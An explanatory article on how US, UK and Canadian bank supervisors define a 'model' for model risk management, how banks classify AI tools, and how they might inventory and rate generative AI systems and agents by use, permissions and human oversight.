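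Two banks could therefore buy the same monitoring software and classify it differently, and both could be right. In *U.S. federal banking agencies issue statement and RFI on model risk management*, the law firm Davis Polk interpreted the statement as a response to bankers' complaints that applying the model guidance to these systems was too burdensome and delayed improvements to them.

The complaint had some merit, since monitoring systems differ from credit models in ways that affect how a bank should check them. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but a bank that reports a suspicious customer may never learn whether the customer was laundering money, so it often can't compare predictions with outcomes. Banks also accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real case, and they may have to change their systems quickly when criminals change their methods. The agencies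 said that in appropriate circumstances a bank could make less important changes without revalidating the model, or could revalidate only parts of it.

The agencies were less flexible about testing. They expected sound risk management whatever a bank called its system. For automated monitoring, they said this included regular reviews of the thresholds and independent validation of the method. The model guidance was not legally binding, but the rules on anti-money-laundering programmes were. Mondaq's *Agencies review supervisory model risk management guidance and BSA/AML compliance* therefore warned that a regulator could easily find a bank in breach of those rules for using an untested system.

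A wider definition would have ended the argument over which systems to call models. But it would also have covered systems that only add up cash, without making anyone better at judging whether a threshold catches criminals. The legal duty already applied to the bank's compliance programme, which includes its monitoring software whether or not that software is a model. In April 2026, the agencies replaced both the statement and the 2011 guidance.

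### Why a bank might prefer the word "tool"

No such law covered most other software. If a bank decided that a pricing spreadsheet was not a model, the spreadsheet could go without independent validation.

A business unit could save months by persuading colleagues that its new tool wasn't a model and so didn't need validation. Validation was expensive. Large banks validated up to 100 models a year before the 2011 guidance and closer to 300 eight years after the financial crisis, according to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. Model risk teams had grown tenfold, and some had trouble finding qualified staff. Traders had also lost control over the models they used.

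The article describes two ways banks tried to avoid validation. One was to define a model as something else. The other was to build a "super model" that generates other models, and validate only the super model. Suppose a bank uses a program to produce a separate pricing formula for each of 200 products. If validators approve the program after looking at a few typical products, they may miss an error in the formula for an unusual one. The super model is already in the inventory, so a wider definition would not reveal the problem. The bank would need a rule for when a generated formula counts as a model of its own.

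Many of the tools outside the inventory were end-user tools, which business staff build for themselves, mostly in Excel but also in programming languages such as Python. According to UK Finance's *When model and end user computing governance collide*, banks often used the names "tools" or "calculators" for applications that were important but not quite models. These applications escaped IT departments' scrutiny and got less attention than models. They often far outnumbered the models, and many banks still struggled to list them accurately.

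Surveys also suggest that inventories were incomplete, though they don't show by how much. The Risk Management Association (RMA), an industry body, surveyed 53 banks and other financial firms for its *Model Risk Management Survey* (2023). The RMA first had to clarify its terms, and settled on "critical calculators, end-user computing tools, and key spreadsheets" for quantitative tools that are not models. In RMA Journal's *Highlights and Analysis from RMA's Second Model Risk Management Survey*, an interviewee said that more firms were reporting such tools than the year before. Banks may have been finding tools they had overlooked, or the survey's question may just have become clearer. Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* describes banks bringing "previously unmanaged analytical assets" into formal governance, which implies that earlier inventories had left them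 out. Moody's has an interest in this trend because it sells risk software to banks.

However, *Managing Bank Model Risk in the Age of AI*, from the consultancy Capco, reports that supervisors looked closely at inventories and told banks to apply the definition to critical tools, even ones that did not seem to meet it. Capco also says that most banks now list their anti-money-laundering system as a model regardless of how it works. If so, a tool's label may depend as much on whether examiners ask about it as on its design. Banks have reason to list too many tools where examiners look and to save money by listing too few elsewhere.

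A wider definition would have brought in some of the missing tools, but it would also have required more validations and so strengthened the incentive to keep tools off the list. Banks could reduce this incentive by listing every important calculation and fully validating only the risky ones. Staff would then have less reason to argue about what counts as a model. The OCC's 2021 advice to keep an inventory of all quantitative tools was a step in this direction. Someone would still have to decide which tools are risky, and business units would have the same reasons to understate the risk as they had to avoid the model label.

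### A sound model used beyond its purpose

The Gaussian copula was one of the most widely used models in finance before the 2008 crisis. When a bank packages a thousand loans into a security, it needs to know how likely each loan is to default and how strongly defaults tend to occur together. The copula combines the two. In a simple version, each loan *i* has a hidden score:

X*ᵢ* = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z*ᵢ*

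M is a random number that all the loans share, and can stand for the state of the economy. Zᵢ is a random number for that loan alone, and can stand for events such as a borrower's illness. Both follow the normal bell curve. The loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the loan's individual chance of default. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much M matters.

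Suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default, and consider a year so bad for the economy that only one in a hundred is worse. About 17% of the loans default in that year if the correlation is 0.1, and about 41% if it is 0.4. An investor whose part of the security loses money only after 20% of the loans have defaulted loses nothing in the first case and suffers heavy losses in the second. The two calculations differ only in the correlation, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst has to infer it from past defaults or market prices, and an estimate based on one type of loan in good years may be far too low for another type in a crisis.

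According to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, banks nearly destroyed Wall Street by using the copula indiscriminately on trillions of dollars of securities. That overstates the formula's role, since lenders also made many bad loans and banks had borrowed heavily to hold the securities. Critics can also reasonably say that the copula was the wrong model, not just a misapplied one, because it assumes that the link between any two loans fades in the most extreme conditions (unless they are perfectly correlated). The credit scorecards that OCC examiners saw banks apply to new groups and regions in the 1990s are a clearer example of misuse.

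Scorecards and copulas both clearly meet the 2011 definition, so widening it would not have helped. The 2011 guidance also covered misuse and told banks to verify any extension of a model beyond its original scope. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the point, warning that even a "fundamentally sound model" with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

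Validators may not find out when a model is put to a new use. A programmer who changes a formula usually leaves a record in the code, but a manager who starts using the same formula for a different type of loan may leave no record that the model risk team sees. A bank could require approval for new uses, or have the software reject loans outside the approved range. Both measures apply to the model's use rather than its definition.

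### Models that interact

An inventory lists models one at a time, but models can affect one another. In 2011 supervisors told banks to manage model risk in aggregate as well as for each model. Aggregate risk includes interactions between models and reliance on shared assumptions, data or methods. Supervisors kept this description almost unchanged in 2026.

A firm-wide inventory can show some of these links, such as thirty models that all use the same credit bureau score, if each entry lists the model's dependencies. If a bank misses such a link because it left the dependencies out, the cause is incomplete records rather than its definition of a model.

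An inventory is much less useful when the models belong to different companies. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, reported that an investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

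High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then traded them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. If the volume in one minute was 10,000 contracts, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If the firms then doubled the volume by trading among themselves, the program would try to sell 1,800, even though no new long-term buyers had appeared.

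Each program worked roughly as its owner had designed it. The fund's program applied a fixed percentage to a count of trades, so it might not have been a model at all under the 2011 definition. Treating it as a model would not have shown anyone the danger, because the fund and the other firms could not see each other's programs. A validator at the fund could still have asked what would happen if volume rose without an increase in real demand, and might have recommended a minimum price.

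The measure that helped that day applied to the whole market. The futures exchange had an automatic system that paused trading when the next trades were about to move the price too far. It paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

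## How have bank supervisors redrawn the definition since 2011?

In 2023, British supervisors widened the definition of a model from the 2011 American guidance. Canadian supervisors widened it further in 2025, while the American agencies narrowed their own definition in April 2026. The table compares the main clauses, slightly shortened.

| Clause | US, 2011 | UK, 2023 | Canada, 2025 | US, 2026 |
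|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Quantitative method, system or approach | Same as US, 2011 | Application of assumptions or techniques | *Complex* quantitative method, system or approach |
| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Same as US, 2011 | Theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions, or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
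| What it produces | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results | Quantitative estimates |
| Fixed rules | No separate clause | Not models, but complex and important ones may need model controls | Possibly covered as "judgmental" assumptions | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them |
| Institutions | Banks of any size, though the FDIC applied it mainly from $1 billion in assets | Firms allowed to calculate capital with their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets |

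### Britain: written outputs and complicated rules

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defined a model in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The definition repeats the American wording of 2011 almost to the end, where it replaces "quantitative estimates" with "output" and adds that this can be quantitative or qualitative, as the reprint by Better Regulation shows. Under the PRA's definition, a program that reads a company's annual report and returns a written warning about its management can now count as a model. The method itself must still be quantitative, so a loan officer's written opinion doesn't count.

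The PRA (2023) treats models as one kind of quantitative method, whose outputs are estimates or forecasts and so are always uncertain. It did not reclassify rule-based software as models. A rule that rejects every applicant under 18, for example, involves no such uncertainty. But the PRA observed that technology was allowing rule-based methods to become "vastly more complex and statistically orientated", and it told banks to consider applying model controls to those that are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions.

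The British approach partly fixes a problem in the 2011 guidance, which puts a tool's classification before its use. A British bank has to look at how a tool affects its decisions before it can exclude the tool. But the bank still judges for itself what is complex and only has to "consider" the controls, so a business unit that wants to avoid validation has some room to argue.

The wider definition applies to relatively few firms. After consulting the industry, the PRA limited the policy in *PS6/23* (2023) to firms with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. A lender that calculates its capital with the regulators' standard formula is outside the policy, even if it relies heavily on AI to choose borrowers.

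### Canada: a broad definition and a later filter

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and federally regulated insurers. Its earlier guideline covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *New Guidance for AI Models*. OSFI released the replacement, *Guideline E-23*, in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the new definition, a model applies assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", to input data to "generate results", and neither the method nor the result has to be quantitative.

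Read literally, this definition could cover a checklist that an experienced lender wrote from memory. When financial firms complained during the consultation that it was too broad, OSFI replied in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23* that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". Under the guideline, an institution first identifies its models and then rates the inherent risk of each, meaning the risk before any controls. Only models with more than negligible risk have to go into the inventory and through the full set of controls. The rating depends partly on the model's complexity and autonomy, and partly on what the institution uses it for and how it affects customers.

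Firms also asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents or writing marketing emails with ChatGPT, from the requirements for critical models. OSFI offered no general exemption and left institutions to rate a model by how they use it. A bank could therefore decide that its letter-writing tool carries negligible risk, but it would have to use a rating process to do so and keep track of the exemption.

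The argument therefore shifts from the tool's label to its risk rating, and so is at least about how much harm the tool could do.

OSFI was stricter about AI that institutions buy from others. Firms had asked for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after putting them into use, and for clarity about vendors who won't share documentation. OSFI gave no grace period and made no allowance for unwilling vendors. It did let institutions adopt an exceptions policy that lets them use a model for limited purposes before validation is complete. For models that keep learning, each institution must set its own criteria for a material change. California's legislators left a similar decision to AI developers.

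### The United States: only complex methods

The American agencies issued their new guidance on 17 April 2026. Bankers usually call it SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve's covering letter, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. The definition in the Federal Reserve's text adds the word "complex" and drops mathematical theories, along with the earlier reference to techniques and assumptions. It also expressly excludes two kinds of tool:

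- **Simple arithmetic**, "such as those found within spreadsheets".
- **Deterministic rule-based processes and software**, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same output.

The exclusion for arithmetic does not cover everything in Excel. The spreadsheets that ran JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, for example, applied a statistical theory, so they would presumably still count as part of a model.

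The agencies did not define "complex", and they also list complexity among the things that make a model riskier. A bank therefore considers complexity twice, first to decide whether it has a model and then to decide how risky the model is. The small-business scorecard described earlier, for example, adds up points for 11 variables. The addition is simple, but the developers used statistics to set the points. The agencies probably meant to include the scorecard, since they wrote that their principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models". But a head of lending who wants to skip validation can now argue that a scorecard with 11 variables is not complex enough to count as a model.

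The same problem arises with the money-laundering rule for small shops. Its threshold came from a statistical analysis, so the second exclusion arguably doesn't apply, but it is unclear whether the rule is complex. The new definition does settle easier cases, such as a program that only adds up cash deposits.

For tools that count as models, the new guidance links scrutiny to use more explicitly than the old guidance did. The FDIC and the other agencies base a model's "materiality" on its purpose and its exposure, by which they mean how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. They give the size of the loan portfolio as one measure of exposure. If a bank considers a model immaterial, the bank may need to do little more than identify it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

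The agencies also describe model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 text referred to adverse consequences generally. Wrongly rejecting a borrower harms the borrower but may cost the bank nothing. Consumer protection and fair lending laws still cover many such cases, but a bank that follows only the model guidance has less reason to look for them.

The revised guidance drops many of the detailed expectations. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* that the guidance no longer sets an interval for reviewing models or expressly calls for a contingency plan if a vendor fails. The agencies describe a model inventory as "common industry practice" but don't tell banks to keep one. The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line if it has many complex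 models or unusual activities.

Most importantly, the agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance was never legally binding, but it repeatedly mentioned supervisory expectations, and banks could not be sure what would happen if they ignored it. A footnote now preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model therefore cannot rely on the missing validation alone and has to show that the bank broke a law or acted unsafely.

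The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and its 2021 handbook for examiners. The handbook contained the OCC's advice on tools and AI outside the model definition, which had partly made up for how narrow the 2011 text was.

### Footnote 3 and generative AI

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance in its third footnote, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." Generative AI produces content such as text or computer code. All other AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, remains in scope. The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management and governance practices to guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

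The excluded tools are still subject to supervision. Sullivan & Cromwell read the footnote as leaving them under the risk management expectations that apply to everything a bank does. For a customer chatbot, the bank might use its purchasing rules to check the supplier and its compliance department to check what the chatbot tells people about loan terms. The bank would have to decide for itself who tests the answers and how often.

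The agencies drew this line by technology, so two tools that do the same job can fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose one bank decides on mortgages with a machine-learning scorecard, and another uses a tool built on a large language model, which reads the application and recommends approval or refusal. The scorecard is a model under the guidance and the second tool is out of scope, even though a mistake by either could keep a family from buying a home.

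The boundary is also unclear because the agencies defined neither "generative" nor "agentic". An agent is a system that may contain a model that the guidance would cover if the bank used it alone. If a bank connects its scorecard to software that approves loans and pays out the money without human involvement, the bank could plausibly call the result agentic. The guidance would presumably still cover the scorecard, but the footnote does not make clear whether the guidance also covers the software that acts on the score.

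Banks also combine the two kinds of technology. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion article in American Banker, describes auditors following data from a generative AI tool through a bank's credit models to its reserves for expected loan losses. Of the two, only the credit model is in scope. But the agencies count input quality among the sources of a model's risk, so anyone who validates the credit model properly will have to examine what the generative tool feeds into it.

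### Four tools under each definition

Suppose a lender is covered by every supervisor in the table and has four tools. A spreadsheet adds up the loans each branch made last month. Rules-engine software applies 300 if-then rules that staff wrote from experience, and turns away a third of applicants. A machine-learning scorecard estimates each remaining applicant's chance of default. A chatbot built on a large language model answers customers' questions.

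| Tool | US, 2011 | UK, 2023 | Canada, 2025 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Probably not a model | Not a model | Probably not a model | Excluded |
| Rules engine | Probably not a model | Not a model, but the bank should consider model controls | Probably a model | Excluded |
| Machine-learning scorecard | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Chatbot | Probably not a model | Probably a model | Model, with controls that depend on its risk | Excluded |

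The definitions agree on the spreadsheet and the scorecard. They differ on the rules engine, which probably affects more applicants than anything else in the table. The American agencies exclude it because no statistics went into its rules. Under the British policy, it is complex and clearly has a material bearing on lending. In Canada, the staff's experience fits the phrase "judgmental assumptions". But a bank could object that OSFI also describes a model's processing component as identifying relationships between inputs, which a list of fixed rules may not do.

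On most readings, the 2011 definition excluded the chatbot because its answers are text. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, so it is a quantitative method with a qualitative output and fits the main British clause. It fits less well with the PRA's description of model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, since few people would call a reply about overdraft fees a forecast. The Canadian position is clearer, because the definition of AI quoted in *OSFI New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines* (Deeth Williams Wall, 2026) lists "content" among its outputs, and OSFI had the chance to exempt tools like ChatGPT but did not.

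### Why the agencies narrowed the definition

The agencies attributed the rewrite to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. In its news release, the OCC (2026) also presented it as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". Banks had a legitimate complaint about that burden, because validation had become expensive. Excluding simple arithmetic does little to weaken oversight, because a column of sums contains no estimate for a validator to test.

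The case for excluding generative AI is weaker. The agencies say only that it is new and changes quickly. The June article in American Banker defends their decision at more length. It argues that validation before use suits a credit model with fixed inputs and a documented method, but is "nearly impossible" for a tool that its vendor keeps updating and that staff apply to problems its developers never foresaw. The article adds that not using AI is also risky. Criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software, and a bank that must finish a long validation before defending itself with similar tools may be less safe.

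The argument about validation is more convincing for a general assistant that staff can use for anything than for a tool with one task. A bank could run its language-model mortgage tool on a thousand past applications, compare the recommendations with what happened to the loans, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. As for urgent defensive uses, the new American guidance already lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation if it adds suitable controls, and OSFI's exceptions policy serves a similar purpose. The agencies did not need to leave out the whole technology to address either problem.

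Canada is a counterexample, since OSFI faced the same fast-changing products but kept the same principles for every type of model. It is too early to say whether this approach works, because the guideline doesn't take effect until May 2027 and some institutions may be unable to get the documents they need from AI developers.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 framework fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests its AI and who is accountable for it, but the bank has to guess what a good answer would be. The article also points out that AI agents can pass errors to one another when one agent's output becomes the next one's input. The new guidance tells banks to consider interactions among models, but it excludes generative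 and agentic AI, the tools for which the critic thinks this advice matters most.

The same article overstates the legal force that the 2011 guidance had. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found the guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. The law also covers many documents that aren't legally binding, so the finding did not make the guidance binding.

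The exclusion also has a smaller practical effect than the argument over it might suggest. A bank with a machine-learning scorecard has a description of good practice, which it can depart from without criticism, while a bank with a generative loan tool has none. Examiners can intervene at either bank if it breaks the law or behaves unsafely. The second bank mainly lacks advice, and bringing generative AI into scope would provide that advice without requiring any bank to follow it.

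Some politicians want firmer powers. In September 2026, a group of attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The next month, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could hinder oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

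### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued the guidance, they said they would publish a request for information "in the near future". It would invite banks and the public to comment on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

The agencies' consultation on AI was still only a plan in May, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), which also reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted to assess whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future". It was still a plan in June, when The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that regulators were privately asking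 banks how they used AI. In September the agencies opened a separate consultation on how banks manage outside suppliers, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). That consultation may matter to banks that license their AI.

Examiners have also started to get their own instructions. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of them far below the $30 billion threshold. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners, mainly covering the generative and agentic AI that it had left out in April.

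## How should a bank count one AI model with many uses?

The inventory record for the small-business scorecard works because the bank built the formula for one purpose and decides when to change it. A general-purpose model from an outside developer fits the same form badly. Under "purpose", the bank could write "general assistance", which gives a validator nothing to test. Or it could list every task that staff have found for the model, but the list would soon be out of date because an employee can create a new use by typing a different request, without new software or a new contract.

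The bank also loses control over which version of the model it uses. Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but they eventually retire it. When the bank records how long it expects the model to remain valid, it is guessing at the developer's release schedule.

Even a perfect entry for the model leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent handles complaints about card fees. It has instructions to refund anyone who has been a customer for more than a year, looks up the fee rules in a database, and can pay money into accounts up to a set limit. If an employee changes "a year" to "a month", loads an old fee table or raises the payment limit, the agent will treat customers differently, even though the model's parameters are the same.

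The 2011 guidance left open whether a new use of a model needed its own entry. This hardly mattered for a scorecard with two uses, but a bank that puts one model to forty uses could have one entry or forty, depending on the answer.

### One model, six systems and forty uses

Suppose the bank from the first example, which had three systems built on one licensed model, has since turned the drafting tool into a general assistant for staff and added three agents. All six systems run on the same version of the model, and the bank identifies 40 uses in a survey of its departments.

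| System | Uses | Examples | What it can do without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | 28 | Letters, translations, summaries of company reports | Nothing outside its own window |
| Customer chat window | 5 | Questions about fees or lost cards | Send answers to customers |
| Loan tool | 3 | Recommendations on mortgages, car loans and overdrafts | Nothing; a loan officer decides |
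| Refund agent | 2 | Disputed card fees, duplicate charges | Refund up to $200 |
| Invoice agent | 1 | Bills from the bank's suppliers | Schedule payments |
| Fraud agent | 1 | Suspicious card transactions | Freeze a card for a day |

A register of models would have one entry, a register of systems six, and a register of uses 40.

The figure of 40 uses is much less reliable than the other two. Somebody decided to count letters about missed payments and letters about new savings accounts as one use, "customer letters". A different employee might have counted 12 uses, or 200. One workable rule is to split a use whenever the bank would check the parts differently. A badly worded letter about missed payments may break debt collection law, so these letters probably need their own entry. But a department that wants to avoid the extra checks has a reason to leave them under "customer letters", just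 as business units had a reason to call a model a tool.

### Three changes, three registers

The table shows what the bank could learn from each register after three ordinary changes.

| Change | Register of models | Register of systems | Register of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | A new version, but not which uses it affects | Six systems to test, if entries give the version | Nothing, unless entries name the model |
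| Staff start using report summaries in loan decisions | Nothing | Nothing | A new purpose, if somebody reports it |
| The refund agent's limit rises from $200 to $2,000 | Nothing | A new permission, if entries list permissions | Nothing, because the purpose is the same |

An update may be the hardest change to judge, even though it is the easiest to notice, because it can improve a model's overall performance while worsening it for one use. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 of the model's answers in the week before an update and another 10,000 in the week after, with 500 mortgage recommendations in each sample. Total errors fall from 400 to 300, but mortgage errors rise from 10 to 25. If the bank tracked only the overall error rate, it would record an improvement from 4% to 3%, even though the rate for mortgages rose from 2% to 5%.

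The change of purpose is harder to notice. Relationship managers used the staff assistant to summarise companies' annual reports before meetings. Then a credit analyst began pasting the summaries into loan files, and the credit committee came to rely on them. A summary that leaves out a lawsuit may now lead to a bad loan, when before it would have led to an awkward meeting. One entry in the register of uses is now wrong and will stay wrong until someone tells the person who maintains the register.

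The new refund limit does not change the model or the purpose. But if the agent makes 300 refunds a day, the limit raises the most it could wrongly pay out daily from $60,000 to $600,000.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the OCC's new term for AI, though researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Citing a recent executive order, the OCC applies its term to everything that federal law already defined as AI, including ordinary customer chatbots, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

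The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI and has sixteen components, including privacy and internal audit. Permitted purpose and risk classification matter most for an inventory.

A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists what a bank may document before it puts a system or agent to work, and again after any material change:

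- what the system is for, and what it is not for
- who or what may call on it
- which data and other systems it may access
- what actions it could take
- when a person should review its work or suspend it

For the refund agent, this record would include the $200 limit, so raising the limit would mean changing the record. The bank's inventory may then link these boundaries to the system's owner, origin and degree of autonomy, and to the bank's plans for monitoring it and operating without it.

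A bank may assess risk separately for each use case. Morrison Foerster lists factors that include whether the bank can reverse a mistake, how sensitive the data are, how broad the system's permissions are and what else depends on the system. The bank may also check privacy for each use case, and revisit those checks when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. To do all this, a bank would need to know which uses run on which system and which systems run on which model. The OCC has therefore described most of what a linked inventory would contain, but it has not told any bank to build one.

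The OCC also suggests that some principles of model risk management may be useful for generative AI and agents, but that banks may vary how often they validate these models, how much each validation covers and how independent the validators are. One reason is that some models come from third parties or change continuously. A bank could repeat a smaller set of tests more often for these models.

### Why a simple agent can outrank a sophisticated model

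The OCC suggests that a bank could rate each use by how much harm a failure would do, how closely people supervise the software and how much the bank lets it decide and do (roughly, the "transfer of agency"), rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that is allowed to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

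Suppose a bank's program pays any supplier's invoice that matches an order, and a flaw in one rule makes it treat a re-sent invoice as new. If suppliers re-send 500 invoices averaging $4,000, the bank pays $2 million it doesn't owe. Knight Capital's losses had a similarly simple cause. A language model that drafts internal memos may make stranger mistakes, but a person reads each memo before anyone acts on it.

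The agencies' April guidance excludes rule-based programs like the one in this example, however much money they can move. A bank that built its inventory from the April definition would therefore leave out the tool that the OCC uses to illustrate high risk.

The three criteria can also rank the same uses differently. A wrong mortgage recommendation could lead to a family losing its home, but a loan officer approves each decision. The refund agent pays customers without anyone's approval, though a wrong refund costs at most $200. A bank could defend ranking either use above the other, but both clearly need more scrutiny than an internal drafting aid built on the same model.

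Human oversight is the easiest criterion to overstate. The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. An employee who spends 90 seconds on each of the agent's 300 daily refunds needs a full working day of seven and a half hours. At 3,000 refunds a day, the same employee could review only one in ten at that pace.

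Approval can also be a formality. If loan officers accept 99% of the loan tool's recommendations after a quick look, either the recommendations are very good or the officers have stopped checking. The bank could find out which by slipping in test files with known errors and counting how many the officers catch.

Rating each use separately can miss the risk of relying on one model. All 28 uses of the staff assistant might reasonably go in the lowest tier, but they and the other 12 uses depend on the same model from one company. If the developer has an outage or releases a faulty update, all 40 uses are affected at once. The OCC expressly avoids implying that banks must add up their AI risk, although it suggests that internal reports may cover concentrations.

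### What banks have to do about it

The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no duties or enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. They are to adjust their work to the importance of the use case and the size of the bank. Existing laws still apply.

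The framework may have more influence than that suggests. Banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding, as Schroeder reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). By the middle of the year, well before November, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were also asking about AI in every routine examination, including its use in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites Reuters. The agencies were mostly gathering facts. A bank that expects these questions has a reason to keep a list of its uses of AI, even if no one requires it.

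State supervisors had moved first. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their umbrella group, released its examination guide on 16 September, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Like the OCC's framework, the guide is a resource for examiners and sorts AI by risk. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the guide covers generative AI.

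The two documents differ mainly in whom they cover. The OCC supervises national banks, while the state guide covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed financial companies that are not banks. A state examiner could therefore question a mortgage company about the same loan tool our bank uses, although the federal guidance on models was not written for such companies. The tone may also differ. The OCC says it is not setting expectations for banks, whereas PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes state regulators as setting expectations for how banks document their use of AI.

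### Linking the registers

The bank could keep all three registers and connect them. Each use would point to the system it runs on, and each system to its model and version. In our example that makes 47 records (one model, six systems and 40 uses) and 46 links. The record for one use might look like this:

| Level | Entry | Who or what updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Refunds of disputed card fees; high tier; owned by the head of card services | The owner, at each review |
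| System | Refund agent; instructions version 12; may read fee rules and pay up to $200 | The software, whenever a setting changes |
| Model | Licensed general-purpose model, September version | The software, whenever the version changes |

The benefit is clearest after an update. Suppose a full test of one use takes five staff-days. If the bank knows only that its model has changed, it has to test all 40 uses, which takes 200 staff-days. With linked records, it can fully test the seven uses in the top tier (three for loans and four for agents) in 35. It could then spend one day on each of the five customer chat uses and two days on a general check of the staff assistant, for a total of 42. With four updates a year, testing would take 168 staff-days instead of 800.

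That saving depends on each use being in the right tier. If the company summaries are still among the 28 low-tier uses when the credit committee starts to rely on them, the next update will affect loan decisions with almost no testing. Software can record versions and permissions automatically, but it can't reliably determine why an employee wanted a summary. The bank could sample requests to the staff assistant, or require analysts to mark any AI-written text they put in a loan file.

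Software engineers already keep part of such a record in a bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. Two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for AI models and datasets. A bank could use a bill of materials to find every system that contains a particular model, but it would still have to record what each system uses the model for.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of a system, such as a single chat session, with information attached for people who deal with that instance. If the refund agent paid the wrong customers one afternoon, investigators could use these identifiers to find out which version, instructions and permissions were in effect. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile where a system can have large effects, such as in financial transactions.

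None of these records helps with AI that the bank doesn't know about. Pape (2026) reports in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that a bank employee uploaded customer data to an unauthorised AI app. The bank said it reached the vendor before a model could train on the data. An opinion article in American Banker asks whether banks can list every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices, and argues that a ban on unapproved tools is only an instruction until the bank can prove that staff follow it. To find such tools, a bank would have to examine network traffic and the software on its devices, because a survey of departments will miss tools that employees don't want to disclose.

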